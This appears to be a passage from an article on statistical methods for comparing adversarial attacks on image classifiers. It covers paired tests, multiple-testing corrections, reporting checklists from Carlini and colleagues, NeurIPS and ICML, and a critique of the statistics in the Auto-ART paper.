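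| Unit of analysis | What counts as one observation, and how many remain after averaging repeats |
| Budgets | The norm, the colour scale, every budget tried, and when the researchers fixed the list |
| Computation | Gradients, forward passes and restarts per input for each attack, and the rule for keeping the best result |
| Test | Its exact version, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how it treats zeros and ties |
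| Family | Which tests belong to it, the correction, and the uncorrected p-values |
| Results | The difference and its interval at every budget, whether or not it is significant |
| Data | The loss for every input, attack, budget and restart |

The name of a test often doesn't identify the exact calculation. "McNemar's test" could mean any of four versions, and their p-values range from 0.033 to 0.055 for the 16 to 6 split in an earlier example.

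The data file is the most useful item, because readers can use it to check most of the others. With 1,000 images, two attacks, five budgets and five restarts, it has 50,000 rows, which is only a few megabytes. Each row should include an image identifier, the attack, the budget, the seed, the loss and the measured perturbation size. Including the logits lets readers compute a different loss. The losses should be unrounded, since rounding creates ties.

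Researchers who can't release the file can still report the mean and standard deviation of the paired differences at each budget, and the two discordant counts. These numbers are enough to redo a t-test or McNemar's test. The Wilcoxon and Westfall–Young procedures need the individual differences.

### An example table and paragraph

The figures below are invented. The interval at 8/255, the primary budget, is a 95% interval. The other four are 98.75% intervals, which together contain all four true differences at least 95% of the time.

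| Budget | Mean loss, A | Mean loss, B | Difference (interval) | SD of differences | p | Holm p | Broken by A only, B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.412 | 0.407 | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) | 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.006 | 6, 2 |
| 2/255 | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.023) | 0.14 | 0.0068 | 0.020 | 13, 6 |
| 4/255 | 1.046 | 1.020 | 0.026 (−0.006 to 0.058) | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 24, 15 |
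| 8/255 (primary) | 2.310 | 2.240 | 0.070 (0.020 to 0.120) | 0.80 | 0.0058 | – | 40, 22 |
| 16/255 | 5.870 | 5.860 | 0.010 (−0.037 to 0.057) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 9, 7 |

The text beside the table might read:

> We compared attacks A and B on one network under the ℓ∞ norm. The estimand is the mean difference in cross-entropy (A minus B) over images like the CIFAR-10 test images that this network classifies correctly. We drew 1,000 such images at random before running either attack, and the image is the unit of analysis. Each attack had five restarts of 100 gradients per image at each budget, and we kept the highest loss. We fixed the budgets, outcome and tests in a dated public file before the main run. The primary test was a two-sided paired t-test at 8/255, where A's loss was higher by 0.070 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.120, p = 0.0058). We planned to test the other four budgets only if this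 test rejected the null hypothesis, with Holm's correction across the four. A was also ahead at 1/255 and 2/255. We could not tell which attack is stronger at 4/255 or 16/255, and the results at 16/255 are compatible with anything from a lead of 0.037 for B to a lead of 0.057 for A. We ran no tests on attack success. These results apply only to this network. The repository contains the loss for every image, attack, budget and restart.

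A reader can check any row by hand. At 8/255, the standard error is 0.80/√1,000 = 0.0253, and dividing the difference of 0.070 by it gives t = 2.77. Testing the other budgets only after the primary test rejects keeps the family-wise error rate for all five tests at 5%, for the same reason as in a fixed sequence.

Readers could not see this result in a table that gave only each attack's mean and standard deviation. If both standard deviations at 8/255 were 1.90, for example, they could run only an unpaired test, which would give p = 0.41.

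### What existing standards ask for

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues for evaluating defences includes a plot of success rate against budget, a comparison of attacks on each example instead of on average, the hyperparameters of every attack, and released code and models. It has no item on significance tests or confidence intervals.

That omission makes some sense for its purpose. A weak attack can leave a defence looking robust when its true accuracy is near zero, and a confidence interval around the measured accuracy would not reveal this. The omission matters more when two working attacks differ by one or two points. Researchers who follow the checklist will already have the results for each example, so a McNemar test would take little extra work.

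NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. Item 7 of the 2026 version asks whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if error bars, intervals or tests accompany at least the experiments behind the main claims. They should also state:

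- which source of variation the error bars capture, such as initialisation or the train/test split
- how they calculated the bars and what they assumed
- whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error

NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. It says authors should report the computation for each run and the total, and disclose whether the project needed more computation than the paper reports, for example for failed experiments. Most attack papers disclose less than this.

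But authors may answer no to any question if they give a reason, and one of NeurIPS's example reasons is that error bars would take too much computation. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors can also answer yes with a standard deviation over three seeds on one fixed set of images. They have to name the source of variation, but it doesn't have to be the one that matters for their claim.

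In its 2024 paper guidelines, which are based on an earlier NeurIPS checklist, ICML asks whether authors reported error bars, "e.g., with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". FGSM gives the same result every time on a fixed model, so error bars over repeated runs would have zero width.

| Item | Carlini and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS, 2026 | ICML, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
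| Success against budget | yes | no | no |
| Comparison on each example | yes | no | no |
| Hyperparameters | yes | yes | yes |
| Amount of computation | no | yes | yes |
| Error bars or intervals | no | yes | yes |
| Significance tests | no | accepted in place of error bars | no |
| Correction for several tests | no | no | no |

ICML's public documents for 2026 are less specific. The call for papers requires reproducible experiments or sound theory, the author instructions encourage authors to submit code, and the main-track review form includes a question about whether the experiments are well designed. None of the three mentions error bars or statistical significance. In 2022, ICML advised authors to report the number of runs and to include measures of variation or confidence as well as averages. It also asked how many values of each hyperparameter they had tried, which would help readers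 spot an attack that was tuned more than its rival.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models instead of attacks. Its standard evaluation is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that includes two versions of APGD. RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop during prediction. It also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, so that it can list the best known robust accuracy for each model. These rules remove some causes of misleading results, but the choice of test images still affects close rankings.

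*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists ten models from the leaderboard, the top two with robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%. If both figures come from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the gap is 38 images. It would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models had different outcomes on fewer than about 376 images. Readers can't tell from the two accuracies whether that is so.

Talluri also lists the statistical methods of nine sources on robustness evaluation. The entries include drops in accuracy, a correlation and a leaderboard ranking. One entry is "Not specified", and none includes a significance test or an interval. The list is too limited to estimate how common tests are in the field, because it covers only nine hand-picked sources and describes each in a few words.

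### How to check a published claim

A reader without access to the data can still check a good deal:

1. **Find the unit.** Work out what the paper counted as one observation, and whether the claim is about new images, new models or new runs. Repeats of the same image or model don't add to the count.
2. **Compute the smallest possible p-value.** For an exact paired test on n units, it is 2/2ⁿ. If the printed p-value is lower, the authors either used a test that relies on a distributional assumption, such as the t-test, or counted more observations than the reader did.
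3. **Count the tests.** Include every budget, model, baseline and outcome that could have produced the claim, then apply Bonferroni to the printed p-value. A result that survives this crude correction will survive Holm's too.
4. **Look for missing budgets.** Compare the budgets in the methods section with those in the results. An unusual budget that appears in only one table deserves suspicion, as does a curve that stops just after the new attack takes the lead.
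5. **Redo the arithmetic.** Check that intervals, differences and percentages agree with the counts, and that the abstract agrees with the results.

The third step can't detect unreported tests. If researchers test five budgets and report only the best result, a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence, but the paper will look the same as if they had tested only one. This is the main reason to fix the budgets in a dated file.

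### Checking Auto-ART

Auto-ART, which Talluri released in 2026, is an open-source tool that tests models with more than 50 attacks. Before running them, it screens each model for gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model much more robust. The paper's statistics appendix compares versions of this screening step rather than attacks, but the same checks apply.

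The screening combines three signals, including RDI, which measures how well a network separates the classes internally, and FOSC, the average size of the loss gradient. Talluri flags a model when FOSC is high. A model whose gradients round to zero, like ResNet-20 in the ballot study, would therefore pass the FOSC check, although the other signals might flag it.

The appendix reports results over five random seeds. It applies a Bonferroni correction for seven configurations and three metrics, which gives 21 tests and a threshold of 0.05/21 = 0.0024. It reports that the full screening step beats both single-signal versions, with p < 0.001, on agreement with AutoAttack's ranking of the models and on detecting gradient masking. It does not name the test used to compute these p-values.

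The seeds change which data RDI uses and where the attacks start, but not the ten models in the ranking or the 12 configurations in the detection test, all of which had known gradient masking. The results over seeds can therefore show that the screening is stable on these models, but a claim about new models would have to treat the model as the unit of analysis.

**The smallest possible p-value.** With five seeds, an exact paired test can't go below 0.0625. An exact unpaired test, which counts the ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, can't go below 2/252, or 0.0079. Neither could pass the threshold of 0.0024. For detection, the smallest p-value comes from assuming that the full version caught everything the single signal caught:

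| Outcome and single signal | Full version | Single signal | Smallest exact paired p | Unpaired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking agreement, FOSC | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.0013 |
| Ranking agreement, RDI | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.11 |
| Detection, FOSC | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0.50 | – |
| Detection, RDI | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.031 | – |

A t-test gives a p-value close to the reported one only in the first row. In the second row, based on the printed figures, a paired t-test could give p < 0.001 only if the two versions' results had a correlation above 0.99 across seeds. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models form 45 pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by 2/45, or 0.044, which is more than the average advantage over RDI alone, 0.04.

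The third row is further from the reported result. Counting every seed as a separate observation would turn 11 against 9 into 55 against 45 out of 60. Even with that pseudo-replication, the smallest possible exact paired p-value is 0.002.

Dividing the significance threshold by 21 is slightly too strict, which does no harm. Only 16 comparisons with the full version are possible, because the seven configurations include the full version itself and one with no screening, which has no ranking or detection result. The missing name of the test is a much bigger problem.

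Talluri lists 14 budgets (five under ℓ∞, five under ℓ2 and four under ℓ1), but the text and tables give no results for individual budgets. The paper finds ℓ1 to be the weakest norm for every model. That ranking depends on how large the ℓ1 budgets were compared with the others, so a reader would need the separate results to judge it.

The abstract reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. In the results section, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 points is the drop from ℓ∞ robustness to the worst case. The appendix gives an exact 95% interval of 64% to 100% for 11 detections out of 12, but the standard exact method gives 62% to 99.8%.

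The detection rate has another problem that a significance test wouldn't reveal. Talluri chose the FOSC threshold to detect at least 92% of the 12 configurations, then reported a 92% detection rate on those same configurations. Testing the threshold on new configurations would be fairer. Talluri acknowledges that other data or models may need different thresholds.

Some of the results still hold. On these ten models, FOSC alone agrees with AutoAttack much less than the full version does, and RDI is about 30 times as fast as AutoAttack, a difference too large to need a test. But the evidence doesn't show that the full version ranks models better than RDI alone.

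### Intervals, tests or both

In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) doubts that intervals or tests belong in a conference's rules. He calls statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval". He understands why regulators require tests before approving drugs, but says nobody has explained whether or why the NeurIPS rules on error bars improve papers. He also asks why a reader should care whether he handled the normal approximation properly if he runs his code ten times.

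Recht has a point about error bars calculated over ten runs of the same code on the same data. Readers seldom care how an eleventh run would turn out, and a bar showing the spread between runs can make a paper look rigorous without supporting its claim. But the objection is weaker for an interval calculated over 1,000 images, because people will use the attack on other images. Recht is also right to want a reason to believe that a checklist leads authors to report that interval.

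The argument for reporting only intervals is that they make most tests redundant. If the 95% interval for a mean difference excludes zero, the matching two-sided test rejects at the 5% level. The interval also shows the size of the effect, which can't be read from a p-value alone because the p-value also depends on the number of images.

With tests, readers also tend to sort budgets into successes and failures. In the example, A's lead is significant at 8/255 and not at 4/255, but this doesn't show that the lead differs between the two budgets. Showing that requires a separate test on the change in each image's paired difference between the budgets.

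Tests still have some advantages over intervals. Holm's procedure can reject at budgets where simple corrected intervals include zero, as in the earlier example with ten images. Exact tests also keep their error rates in small samples, where many intervals are too narrow. Tests can answer some questions that no single interval can, such as whether the difference varies at all across five budgets. And a test chosen in advance makes it harder for authors to describe an interval from −0.006 to 0.058 as "a clear trend in favour of A".

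Papers that compare attacks should therefore report an interval at every budget and test only the claims they name in advance. If a table has room for only one result, it should be the interval for the paired difference, because readers can calculate an approximate p-value from it but can't calculate the size of the difference from a p-value alone. At 8/255, the interval is 0.100 wide, and dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.0255. The difference of 0.070 is then 2.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.
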